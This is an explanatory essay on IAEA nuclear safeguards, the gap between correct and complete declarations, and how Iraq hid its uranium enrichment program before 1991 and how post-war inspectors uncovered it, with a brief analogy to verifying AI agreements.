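# Detecting Undeclared Nuclear Activity, from Iraq in 1991 to the Additional Protocol, and the Lesson for AI Agreements

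## What nuclear safeguards check, and the difference between a correct and a complete declaration

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-related body, uses to check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Most of this work follows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

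Under safeguards, a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check whether the declaration is correct. It is harder to check whether the declaration is complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. The IAEA gave this little attention until 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had been building a weapons program next to the sites they visited and elsewhere. An agreement to limit AI would face the same difficulty, because inspecting the data centers on a government's list reveals little about any that the government kept off it.

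### From ore to bomb material

A nuclear explosive needs a material whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a very fast chain reaction. Uranium from the ground will not do. About 0.7 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235, which neutrons of any speed can split, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons cannot. (Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons.)

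One way to make material for a bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, nowadays usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets the boundary between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium at 20 percent uranium-235, and bomb designers generally want about 90 percent. The other way is to make plutonium, an element that hardly occurs in nature. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps to plutonium-239. Chemists then reprocess the spent fuel, which means dissolving it and separating the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the intensely radioactive fission products.

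Both routes start at a mine. A nearby mill concentrates the ore into yellowcake, a crude uranium oxide, and a conversion plant purifies it. For enrichment, the plant turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that easily becomes a gas. After enrichment, metalworkers reduce it to metal and shape the parts of a bomb. On the plutonium route, uranium goes to a fuel factory, then into a reactor, then through a cooling pond to a reprocessing plant, and the recovered plutonium goes to the metal shop. This route needs no enrichment, since reactors that use heavy water or very pure graphite to slow their neutrons can run on natural uranium.

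Nearly every stage before the metal shop also has a civilian use, and the NPT leaves states free to own such plants. Inspectors follow the material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, traces this focus to the diplomats who wrote the safeguards rules in 1970 and 1971, who regarded getting the material as the main hurdle to getting a bomb.

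### How the IAEA audits what a state declares

Those diplomats produced a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known in the field by its document number, INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it works much like a financial audit.

The state sets up a national system for accounting for its nuclear material. It sends the IAEA an initial report listing all the material the agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each nuclear facility. The IAEA uses these designs to divide the facilities into "material balance areas", zones small enough that operators can measure every transfer in or out and count what is inside. It then selects "strategic points" within these areas, where inspectors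 can, under normal conditions, get the information they need and no more. After that, the state reports every change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and sends a new balance after each physical stocktaking.

Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records. They weigh containers, take samples, check the calibration of instruments, put tamper-evident seals on stores and, where the state has agreed, install surveillance equipment. Routine inspections cover only the strategic points and the records. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice almost everywhere else, though the IAEA may make some routine visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send escorts with the rest. Inspection effort is also capped, at one sixth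 of an inspector's working year (50 days) for a reactor.

### How much material, and how soon

The aim of safeguards, under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. The diplomats did not define "timely" or "significant". In 1977, a group of technical advisers supplied numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

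A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. Timeliness depends on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA glossary. The detection goals come from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) and applied in 2005 to states without a clean finding on undeclared activity.

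| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Unirradiated high-enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

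Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks these numbers are too generous. His group estimated that a technically advanced state could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium, and it wanted the values for plutonium and high-enriched uranium cut by a factor of about eight. If that estimate is even roughly right, 8 kg of plutonium is too high to meet the IAEA's own definition, because a bomb could be made with less. He accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days to turn metal into bomb parts, because he calculates that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the detection goal of one month is then longer than the conversion takes, and he thinks even a month leaves diplomats too little time to stop it.

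### A material balance, worked through

The IAEA tests the books with one sum. Take what was there at the start of the period (PB), add everything that came in (X), subtract everything that went out (Y), and the result is what the books predict. Subtract what the operator actually finds at the next stocktaking (PE), and the remainder is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

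Suppose a small reprocessing plant begins the year with 30 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in spent fuel and ships out 790 kg. According to its books, it should have 40 kg left. The operator cleans out the pipes, measures the plutonium and finds 37 kg, so 3 kg is missing.

That need not mean theft, because nobody can perfectly measure plutonium that is dissolved in acid or stuck to the inside of equipment. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 percent (one standard deviation) in closing the balance. On 800 kg that is 8 kg, so a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable. But 8 kg is also one significant quantity. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant of this size would show a loss of 8 kg or more about one year in six, and people would soon stop listening to an inspector who raised the alarm at that level.

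The 800 kg is roughly what a pilot-scale plant gets from 80 tonnes of ordinary spent fuel a year, by Cochran's figures. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and he concludes that a state with one of those could take enough for a bomb in about a month without detection, unless someone revealed it. That is true on the arithmetic alone, but cameras, seals and more frequent balances make the theft harder than the annual figure suggests, which is why INFCIRC/153 provides for containment and surveillance alongside accountancy. Most reactors are easier to check because their fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count, so the MUF should be zero.

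### True entries and missing entries

Even a perfect balance covers only recorded material. Safeguards specialists therefore distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves out nothing the state should have declared.

A tax return can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a man reports his salary, the rent from a flat and the interest on his savings. His return is correct because each figure matches the slips from his employer, tenant and bank, but it is incomplete because he left out an account abroad. An auditor could check the three figures every year without finding that account.

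Suppose a state declares one research reactor with 40 fuel assemblies. Inspectors count 40 and confirm that the fuel matches the state's description. Two hundred kilometers away, in a hall the state has never reported, centrifuges are enriching uranium from a domestic mine. The declaration is still correct about the reactor, but it is incomplete. A declaration can also omit activity inside a declared plant. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, lets it absorb neutrons to produce plutonium, and then removes it.

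Correctness and completeness also have to be checked differently. An inspector tests correctness by checking each item on a list. A declaration is complete only if nothing undeclared exists anywhere in the country, so inspectors have no list of places to visit. The IAEA has written in its *Bulletin* that it cannot effectively address completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state, which may be the party hiding something. According to the same article, inspectors historically began with the correctness of a state's initial report.

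### A broad duty and narrow access

INFCIRC/153 contains both ideas, and they are in tension. In paragraph 1 the state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" within its territory or under its control. (Source material is natural or depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.) Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all such material, and the text does not limit this to material the state has declared. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2024), interprets paragraph 2 as setting two tasks, which are to ensure that safeguards cover everything and to verify that the material they cover is not used for weapons.

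Part II of the document, which sets out the procedures, deals almost entirely with the second task. Its measures start from the state's reports, and routine access is limited to the strategic points. Under paragraph 30, the technical result of the inspections is a statement of the material unaccounted for (MUF) in each material balance area, with no corresponding statement about the rest of the country.

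The IAEA's Board of Governors has read paragraph 2 broadly. It reaffirmed in 1995 that these agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness (US Department of Energy, 2021), and the IAEA (2013) describes checking both as its right and its obligation. Paragraph 19 supports this reading because it covers the case where the IAEA cannot verify that a state has not diverted material "required to be safeguarded", which includes a hidden stock. One could still argue for a narrower duty, since paragraph 2 applies "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement" and paragraph 8 lets the IAEA ask only for the minimum of information it needs. The Board's broad reading could not give inspectors access to more places.

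Rosenthal and colleagues blame the pre-1991 neglect of completeness partly on the text and partly on habit. The text was a compromise between governments that wanted intrusive inspection and governments that did not, and in their account the same pressures later led the IAEA to do less than even the text allowed. In practice the limits came down to a handful of rules:

- Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant that purified it (paragraph 34(c)). Mines and ore mills are outside. Before the starting point, a state has to report only imports, and exports to states without nuclear weapons, and not even those if the purpose is non-nuclear. It need not report yellowcake that it mines and keeps at home.
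- A state may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts from safeguards, up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (counted by a formula that gives less weight to lower enrichment), 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. The IAEA then has no further information about this material and no access to it. Ten tonnes of natural uranium happens to be one significant quantity.
- Until 1992, a state had to hand over the design of a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The state itself chose when that would be. It could therefore finish an entire enrichment plant in silence without breaking its agreement.
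- States report transfers of nuclear material, but not trade in equipment or in non-nuclear material such as graphite. The reasoning was that a buyer with comprehensive safeguards would use the equipment only in safeguarded work, so nobody needed to know. Research without nuclear material also went unreported. Engineers could build and spin centrifuges for years, provided no uranium went in.

Some of this made sense in 1970, because the IAEA had limited money and tracking every drum of ore would have left less for safeguarding plutonium. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the diplomats had to set limits somewhere, but add that those limits became harder to defend as enrichment and plutonium separation grew cheaper and more accessible.

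The IAEA did have one procedure for going beyond declared locations. Under paragraph 73, it can seek a special inspection if it considers the information it has, including the state's own explanations, inadequate for its responsibilities. The inspection may cover additional locations, but only after consultation and "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board and then to arbitrators, or the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, the matter may go to the UN Security Council. Because of this, diplomats came to see a request for a special inspection as an accusation. The Director General would make one only if he could put a compelling case to the Board, and his inspectors, who routinely went only to declared locations, were poorly placed to help him build that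 case.

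## How Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors before 1991

Iraq signed the NPT in 1968 and later accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors checked the nuclear material it declared, and the declaration was mostly correct but badly incomplete. When a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991 over its invasion of Kuwait, the country had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for almost a decade. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), the former inspectors Davis and Kay estimated that the effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion. They found no record that any NPT member had asked for a special inspection in Iraq or offered data that warranted one.

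In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was about to start up, because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) dates Iraq's formal decision to enrich uranium to late that year. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the program, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the raid. His claim warrants some skepticism because it puts the blame on Israel, and because Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before the raid. Iraq says it did not formally decide to build a weapon until 1988, with the first one due in the summer of 1991.

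### The undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha

The early work took place at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. Iraq had declared three facilities there: a Soviet-built research reactor, a smaller French one and a laboratory that made fuel. Inspectors had routine access only to the strategic points inside those three facilities, on a large site. The Institute for Science and International Security's *List of Buildings at Al-Tuwaitha* shows that much of the site looked ordinary, with a restaurant, training offices, workshops and biology laboratories around the Soviet reactor in building 13.

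According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraqi staff worked in buildings that no inspector had visited. There they separated plutonium, turned uranium oxide into metal and into the compounds that enrichment plants use, and worked on neutron initiators, which start a bomb's chain reaction at the right moment. They also ran machines for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which enriches uranium with large magnets. According to Albright, the larger machines at Tuwaitha were in building 80 and began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988.

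The plutonium work used one of the inspected reactors, which the Soviet Union had supplied. The supplier had also provided a model fuel bundle for display. Iraqi engineers filled it with undeclared uranium, irradiated it in the reactor and then separated about 3 grams of plutonium, as Davis and Kay describe. They got another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The IAEA's own total is slightly lower, at about 5 grams from three rounds of reprocessing, according to extracts from its reports on the Federation of American Scientists page *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Both totals are tiny compared with the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. But Iraq had irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor, and the inspectors who visited it did not notice.

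### Sites away from Tuwaitha

For production, Iraq built elsewhere. The last column of the table follows the reading of Iraq's safeguards agreement by Rosenthal and colleagues.

| Site | Purpose | State in January 1991 | Did Iraq have to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jesira, near Mosul | Converting ore concentrate into uranium dioxide and into uranium tetrachloride, the feed for EMIS | Operating | Yes |
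| Tarmiya, north of Baghdad | First EMIS production plant, with 90 machines planned | Eight machines running | Yes |
| Ash Sharqat, 200 km northwest of Baghdad | Copy of Tarmiya | Buildings 80–90 percent complete, no machines | Not yet |
| Rashdiya, on Baghdad's northern edge | Developing gas centrifuges | Prototype tested with uranium gas | Yes, once uranium went in |
| Al Furat, south of Baghdad | Making centrifuges | Under construction | Not yet |
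| Al Atheer | Designing and building the bomb | Under construction | Not yet |

The three entries marked "not yet" follow from the 180-day rule. Iraq probably did not intend to send the IAEA the plans for Ash Sharqat half a year before start-up. But until that date, inspectors could not have told from the paperwork whether a state was hiding a plant or merely building one.

Albright infers that Ash Sharqat was also a backup, meant to ensure that one plant would survive if an enemy found the other. Foreigners knew about Tarmiya because a Yugoslav firm had built it. Iraqi builders then used the same plans to build Ash Sharqat on their own in an isolated area. Iraq could not staff both sites, so in 1990 the managers decided to fill Tarmiya with machines first and proceed slowly at Ash Sharqat.

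### Iraqi ore and foreign machines

Iraq declared the uranium ore concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal and left it untouched. Its secret program used domestic ore. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of concentrate at Al Qaim and sent it to Al Jesira. If the concentrate was about four-fifths uranium by weight, that is about eight significant quantities. Iraq did not have to report domestic concentrate, but it broke its reporting obligations when it purified the uranium at Al Jesira without declaring it. The IAEA had no record of the domestic concentrate, so it could not have noticed that any was missing.

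Iraq also got equipment from abroad, and the IAEA received no reports of it. Rosenthal and colleagues mention the designs and equipment for Al Jesira, high-voltage power supplies for the EMIS machines and whole centrifuge assemblies. The centrifuge program relied most on foreign help. In 1988 Iraqi engineers approached H+H Metalform, a German company already helping with their missiles, and it put them in touch with German centrifuge experts. One of them, Bruno Stemmler, brought two secret assembly drawings to Baghdad that August and later supplied about 70 classified technical reports. In 1989 about 20 Iraqis attended courses at Interatom, a German firm that built centrifuge cascades (linked rows of machines). They later told inspectors that they had slipped into classified areas and copied the dimensions of the pipework.

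Davis and Kay report that inspectors eventually found enough aluminum tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough iron cores for 10,000 motors. Some manufacturers may not have known who the final customer was. But several machine tools came with fittings useful only for centrifuges, and the inspectors had little doubt that the middlemen understood the purpose.

### How EMIS works, and why experts had dismissed it

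EMIS sorts uranium atoms by weight. Operators vaporize uranium tetrachloride, turn the uranium into charged ions and accelerate them through about 35,000 volts into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a magnet, which bends their path into a circle. An ion of uranium-238 is about 1.3 percent heavier than one of uranium-235. The radius of the circle grows with the square root of the mass, so the heavier ion follows a circle about 0.6 percent wider. In Iraq's main production machine, where the radius was 1.2 meters, the two beams would be about 15 millimeters apart after half a turn, far enough for separate graphite pockets to catch them.

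The method is slow because it collects uranium one ion at a time. Iraq designed each ion source for a current of 150 milliamperes, which delivers about 32 grams of uranium a day when running continuously. Less than a quarter of a gram of that is uranium-235, so one source would need some 300 years to collect a significant quantity. A higher current delivers more uranium but also makes the beams spread and overlap. The machine must also be shut down after each batch so that workers can open it and recover the uranium.

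The United States had used electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) to make highly enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, in machines called calutrons, and after the war it declassified much of the technology. Experts came to think the method was too slow and costly for anyone to choose again, but Iraqi planners, who compared the options in 1981, disagreed. The physics was in the open literature, and export controls did not cover the main equipment. EMIS also has no fast-moving parts, which suited engineers with little experience, and one broken machine does not stop the others. Davis and Kay add that Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, much of it from hydroelectric dams that often stood idle.

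Iraq could also buy what it needed for EMIS more easily than for a centrifuge program. The magnets needed iron pole pieces 4.5 meters across, which Iraq ordered from a European foundry as rough castings. It did the final machining at home because the finished shape could have revealed their purpose. Buried cables carried the enormous amounts of power the plant at Tarmiya needed. The plant had no ring of fences or air defenses to draw attention, because the whole surrounding district was a military exclusion zone.

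Davis and Kay call the failure to consider EMIS a major intelligence error, one that spy agencies shared with the IAEA and independent experts. They argue that the experts also underestimated how much modern electronics could improve an old machine, and they credit Iraq with running its separators more than half the time. Albright examined the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized and found that the figure, 55 percent, was a target. At Tuwaitha the larger machines ran at their design currents for only about 15 percent of 1990. At Tarmiya the best month yielded roughly 5 percent of what the designers had planned. I find the progress reports more convincing than the favorable claims, which came largely from Jaffar and his staff. EMIS was a poor way to enrich uranium, as the experts had thought, but they wrongly concluded that nobody would try it.

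### What Iraq had by January 1991

By Iraq's own count, the machines at Tuwaitha had made about 640 grams of enriched uranium, at an average of 7.2 percent uranium-235. Tarmiya had made about 685 grams at 4 percent. Together they contained about 73 grams of uranium-235, about 0.3 percent of a significant quantity. Only 7.3 grams of the uranium was above 20 percent. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official, said Jaffar's people had made this small batch to silence critics of a program that was far behind schedule. The centrifuge group had test machines but no working cascade.

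Iraq had made more progress on the bomb design than on the uranium for it. It wanted an implosion weapon, in which shaped explosives squeeze a core of uranium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Its engineers had high-speed cameras and had done sophisticated work on metals and explosives, but they struggled with the capacitors and detonators needed to fire the charges together. The seventh postwar inspection team concluded that, if Iraq's account was accurate, the country did not yet have a practical design. The version nearing completion was about 120 cm across, too wide for Iraq's existing Al Hussein missile, whose warhead could measure no more than 70–80 cm.

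Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb vary, partly because they measure different things. Davis and Kay put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for one weapon, or mid-1992 to mid-1993 counting from January 1991. They also thought Tarmiya, once complete, could make 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Albright calculates about 13 kg a year from natural uranium if every machine met its design, and perhaps only a few kilograms if the faults persisted. His earliest conceivable dates for the first 15 kg are similar to Davis and Kay's, 1992 with low-enriched feed and mid-1993 with natural uranium, but he expects the real date would have been at least a year or two later.

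Using low-enriched uranium as feed could have raised a plant's yearly output to 40–50 kg. Iraq told the IAEA that this was why it researched chemical enrichment at Tuwaitha. It also had 1.77 tonnes of safeguarded Italian uranium enriched to 2.6 percent. A 1987 planning document was based on a stock of almost exactly that size and enrichment, though its author denied knowing where the material would come from.

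Centrifuges might have overtaken EMIS. Iraq's declared goal was a 1,000-machine plant that would start up in 1994 and produce 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. The possible dates for homemade material therefore run from 1992 to the mid-1990s, and the later end seems more likely to me given how the EMIS machines were performing.

### The crash program of August 1990

Iraq had imported highly enriched uranium in the fuel for its two research reactors, all of it declared and under safeguards. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, the leadership ordered its engineers to use this fuel to build one bomb within six months.

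According to Iraq's later declarations, the plan covered 175 fuel elements containing 39.5 kg of uranium:

| Fuel | Elements | Uranium | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, fresh | 1 | 0.4 kg | 93 percent |
| French, slightly irradiated | 38 | 11.9 kg | 93 percent |
| Soviet, fresh | 68 | 13.7 kg | 80 percent |
| Soviet, highly irradiated | 68 | 13.5 kg | 80 percent |

These figures describe the fuel before irradiation. On that basis, the fuel held about 33 kg of uranium-235, well over one significant quantity. The fresh fuel alone held only 11.3 kg, a figure the IAEA also gives, so an inspector who considered only the fresh elements would have counted less than half a significant quantity.

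Chemists fitted out a shielded building at Tuwaitha to dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium. It was ready just before the bombing began, and by then they had cut the aluminum ends off only one fuel element. They planned to process one element a day, starting with the easy ones, which would have taken almost six months for the whole stock. If they had started with the French fuel, they would have had 15 kg of uranium enriched to about 90 percent, Iraq's target for one weapon, in less than eight weeks, not counting losses. Iraq also wanted to enrich the Soviet fuel further in a small centrifuge cascade at Rashdiya. That plan was in trouble because the UN embargo had cut off the supply of parts and only about 20 of Iraq's 50 centrifuge rotors were usable.

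Before the war, inspectors checked this fuel about every six months. A visit at any time up to mid-January would have found the stock essentially intact. The new extraction equipment was in a building that Iraq had not declared as a nuclear facility, so inspectors had no routine access to it. Once processing began, Iraq could have recovered enough material for a bomb before the next visit, depending on when it fell. Monthly inspections, which the IAEA later made its goal for fresh highly enriched uranium, would have revealed that some 30 fuel elements were missing while Iraq was still short of its target.

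Routine inspection would therefore probably not have caught the diversion before Iraq had the material, but it might have done so before Iraq had a bomb. The Action Team, the IAEA unit that inspected Iraq after the war, concluded that Iraq could not have met its six-month deadline, but could have finished a device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved its remaining technical problems. A missile warhead would have taken significantly longer. Iraq could have turned the inspectors away. That would itself have raised an alarm, but the Security Council had already imposed an embargo and would have had few peaceful measures left to add.

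### Law, habit and intelligence

Some people at the IAEA put most of the blame on the rules. In *Timeline Iraq*, written when he headed the agency's Iraq office, Baute (2004) argues that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if the IAEA had already had the wider rights it gained after 1997. That seems right for Tuwaitha. Keeping a row of magnets in building 80 would have been very risky if inspectors could have asked to see any building on the site. But Iraq already had its production plants elsewhere in the country, and under stricter rules it could have moved the laboratories there too. Baute also thinks the IAEA would have learned more if it had combined a fuller declaration with the open sources of the late 1980s and information from other states.

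Not all of that required new law. In Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections*, Trevor Findlay, an Australian safeguards scholar, blames the culture of the inspectorate. When diplomats negotiated the model agreement in the early 1970s, South Africa proposed restricting safeguards to declared material. The other negotiators voted this down because a state could cheat by declaring less. Yet inspectors later worked much as if the proposal had passed. Nobody trained them to look for signs of undeclared work, and no state had yet committed a major deliberate violation. Most people assumed that a government that wanted a bomb would be unlikely to join the NPT.

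Public warnings about Iraq did not lead to closer scrutiny. Newspapers reported nuclear smuggling, Saddam Hussein spoke openly of his nuclear ambitions, and Israel had bombed a reactor over them. Findlay concedes that inspectors could not use press reports in their assessments and had to rely on declarations and inspections. But this was the IAEA's own practice. Rosenthal and colleagues note that it could have collected open sources under the existing agreement but did not do so systematically. Davis and Kay say its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. They suspect that politics helped Iraq too, because Washington favored it in its war with Iran.

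The inspectors' habits better explain why they missed clues than why they missed buildings. Even a more suspicious inspector at Tuwaitha would have had no right to enter building 80. He could have asked awkward questions and recorded them, and over several years those notes might have given the Director General grounds for a special inspection, but the IAEA had no such record on Iraq.

Intelligence agencies knew more than the IAEA before the war. In the preceding year, several states were tracking and intercepting purchases for the secret centrifuge program, but none of them told the IAEA. At least one state already suspected Tarmiya. The IAEA later wrote in its *Bulletin* that it had seen press speculation but no hard information before the war, and that national sources held what little else there was. But the intelligence agencies also had large gaps in their knowledge. Coalition aircraft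 never attacked Al Furat, which inspectors told the United Nations in 1991 had not previously been known as a nuclear site. Tarmiya became an important target only after a plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out.

Governments kept quiet partly to protect their sources. Rosenthal and colleagues offer a less damning reason as well. Evidence about purchases did not point to a particular place in Iraq, so the IAEA could not have acted on it. They doubt that even a tip about Tarmiya, received in 1990, would have been enough to justify a special inspection.

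The tip would also have been wrong about the method, since the suspicion at the time was of centrifuges. But nobody who entered the main hall at Tarmiya in late 1990 could have overlooked eight machines with magnets weighing over 50 tons each. Getting in before Iraq removed them would have been harder, because consultations would have come first. In the spring of 1991, Iraq stripped Tarmiya of its EMIS equipment before the first inspectors arrived.

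## How inspectors uncovered the program after the Gulf War

The Gulf War ended in February 1991 with Iraq's defeat. On 3 April the UN Security Council set its terms for a formal cease-fire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and everything connected with nuclear weapons. The Council assigned the nuclear part to the IAEA. By November inspectors had exposed the EMIS program, obtained documents about the bomb design and started shipping highly enriched uranium out of the country. They had legal powers that safeguards inspectors lacked, but to find the EMIS equipment they also needed a defector, reconnaissance photographs and a chase by road.

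### Wider powers than safeguards gave

Under Resolution 687, Iraq had 15 days to declare all its material usable in nuclear weapons and any related components, research and factories. It had to hand the material to the IAEA for removal and accept the destruction of the rest. A workshop that made centrifuges was now illegal even if no uranium had ever entered it, and inspectors could order its demolition.

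The resolution provided for "urgent" inspection of the sites Iraq declared and of any others that the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) chose. Broader rights came from letters that the UN and Iraq exchanged in May. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, the letters allowed inspectors to go to any location in Iraq without notice, copy records, interview people, photograph any item and take samples abroad for analysis. In August, after months of obstruction, *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, equipment and records.

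The embargo of August 1990 gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. Other countries could not buy Iraqi goods, including oil, until the UN Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Iraq also risked another war if it obstructed the inspectors. The formal cease-fire had taken effect only because Iraq accepted the Council's resolution, as the Council's president confirmed in a letter of 11 April 1991, so the governments that had just defeated Iraq could treat obstruction as a breach of the cease-fire terms.

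### The Action Team and UNSCOM

UNSCOM dealt with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA with the nuclear one. Washington had wanted UNSCOM to handle everything, according to Hymans (2014), who reviewed Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections. Washington had some reason to distrust the IAEA, which had called Iraq's respect for safeguards "exemplary" shortly before the war. The Security Council compromised by leaving the nuclear work with the IAEA but letting UNSCOM choose which undeclared sites the IAEA's inspectors should visit.

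Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, set up the Action Team on 15 April. Thorne (1992), a member of the team, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that it began in an empty office, with Maurizio Zifferero leading three senior professionals and two clerks. For each mission, the team borrowed inspectors from the IAEA's safeguards department, and governments lent it specialists in enrichment and bomb design.

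UNSCOM arranged aircraft, communications and medical support. It also received intelligence from member states, including satellite and aerial images from two of them. The IAEA had avoided such intelligence before the war. Officials combined the images with agents' reports to draw up a list of targets, and what inspectors saw on one visit helped them decide where to go next.

### Two declarations and a bombed research center

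In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable nuclear material. The IAEA already had reason to doubt this, because its records showed highly enriched reactor fuel at Tuwaitha. Nine days later Iraq declared the material that had been under safeguards before the war, along with 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the ore-processing plant at Al Qaim. The IAEA reports collected by FAS show that Iraq left out Al Jesira, Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer, Rashdiya and Al Furat.

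The first team, 35 people under Demetrius Perricos, flew to Baghdad on 14 May. One of its tasks was to find the reactor fuel, which Iraq might have hidden since the last safeguards inspection. The search went well. Iraqi staff helped with the measurements and showed the inspectors the farmland where Iraq had buried irradiated fuel during the bombing.

The inspectors' other task was to follow up a suspicion, based on information from governments, that Iraq had been enriching uranium with centrifuges. They found no proof at Tuwaitha. Bombs had hit the center of every important building. Iraqi workers had also removed the equipment, wrecked some buildings further after the raids and spread rubble from elsewhere to cover their traces. The inspectors saw signs that records had been burned.

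The inspectors learned more at Tarmiya. Iraq claimed that it made transformers there, but they noticed a huge power supply and long rows of identical electrical cabinets, which made no sense in a transformer factory. Davis and Kay report that two buildings beside the main hall held 132 transformers of one megawatt each. The governments had suspected that Tarmiya was a centrifuge plant. After seeing the site, the inspectors concluded that it was not, but when they left on 22 May they still did not know what the hall was for.

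### The hunt for the magnets

Within weeks, evidence from several sources showed how Iraq had tried to enrich uranium. During the first inspection mission, a defector left Iraq and claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha immediately after the inspectors had left, and these turned out to be parts of EMIS magnets. Veterans of the American calutron program also studied photographs that the first team had taken at Tarmiya. The defector did most to reveal the method, and the reconnaissance showed inspectors where to look for the equipment.

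A second team, under David Kay, began work on 22 June. The next day it went to a military compound at Abu Ghraib, where Iraq had taken the equipment, and guards refused to let it in. The inspectors photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. Iraq opened the gates three days later, after the UN protested, but by then the compound was empty.

Until then, Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every inspection. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another military camp, at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. The guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence. From the top they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back of the camp. Other inspectors drove 30 km around the camp and caught up with the convoy, which had left so hurriedly that many loads were partly uncovered.

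Iraqi security men opened fire as the inspectors took pictures. A United Nations chronology describes warning shots in the air, while Davis and Kay write that the photographers were "fired upon". The Iraqis then searched the photographers but did not get the film. When the inspectors asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one at Fallujah. The inspectors spent two days documenting that it did not carry the equipment they had photographed.

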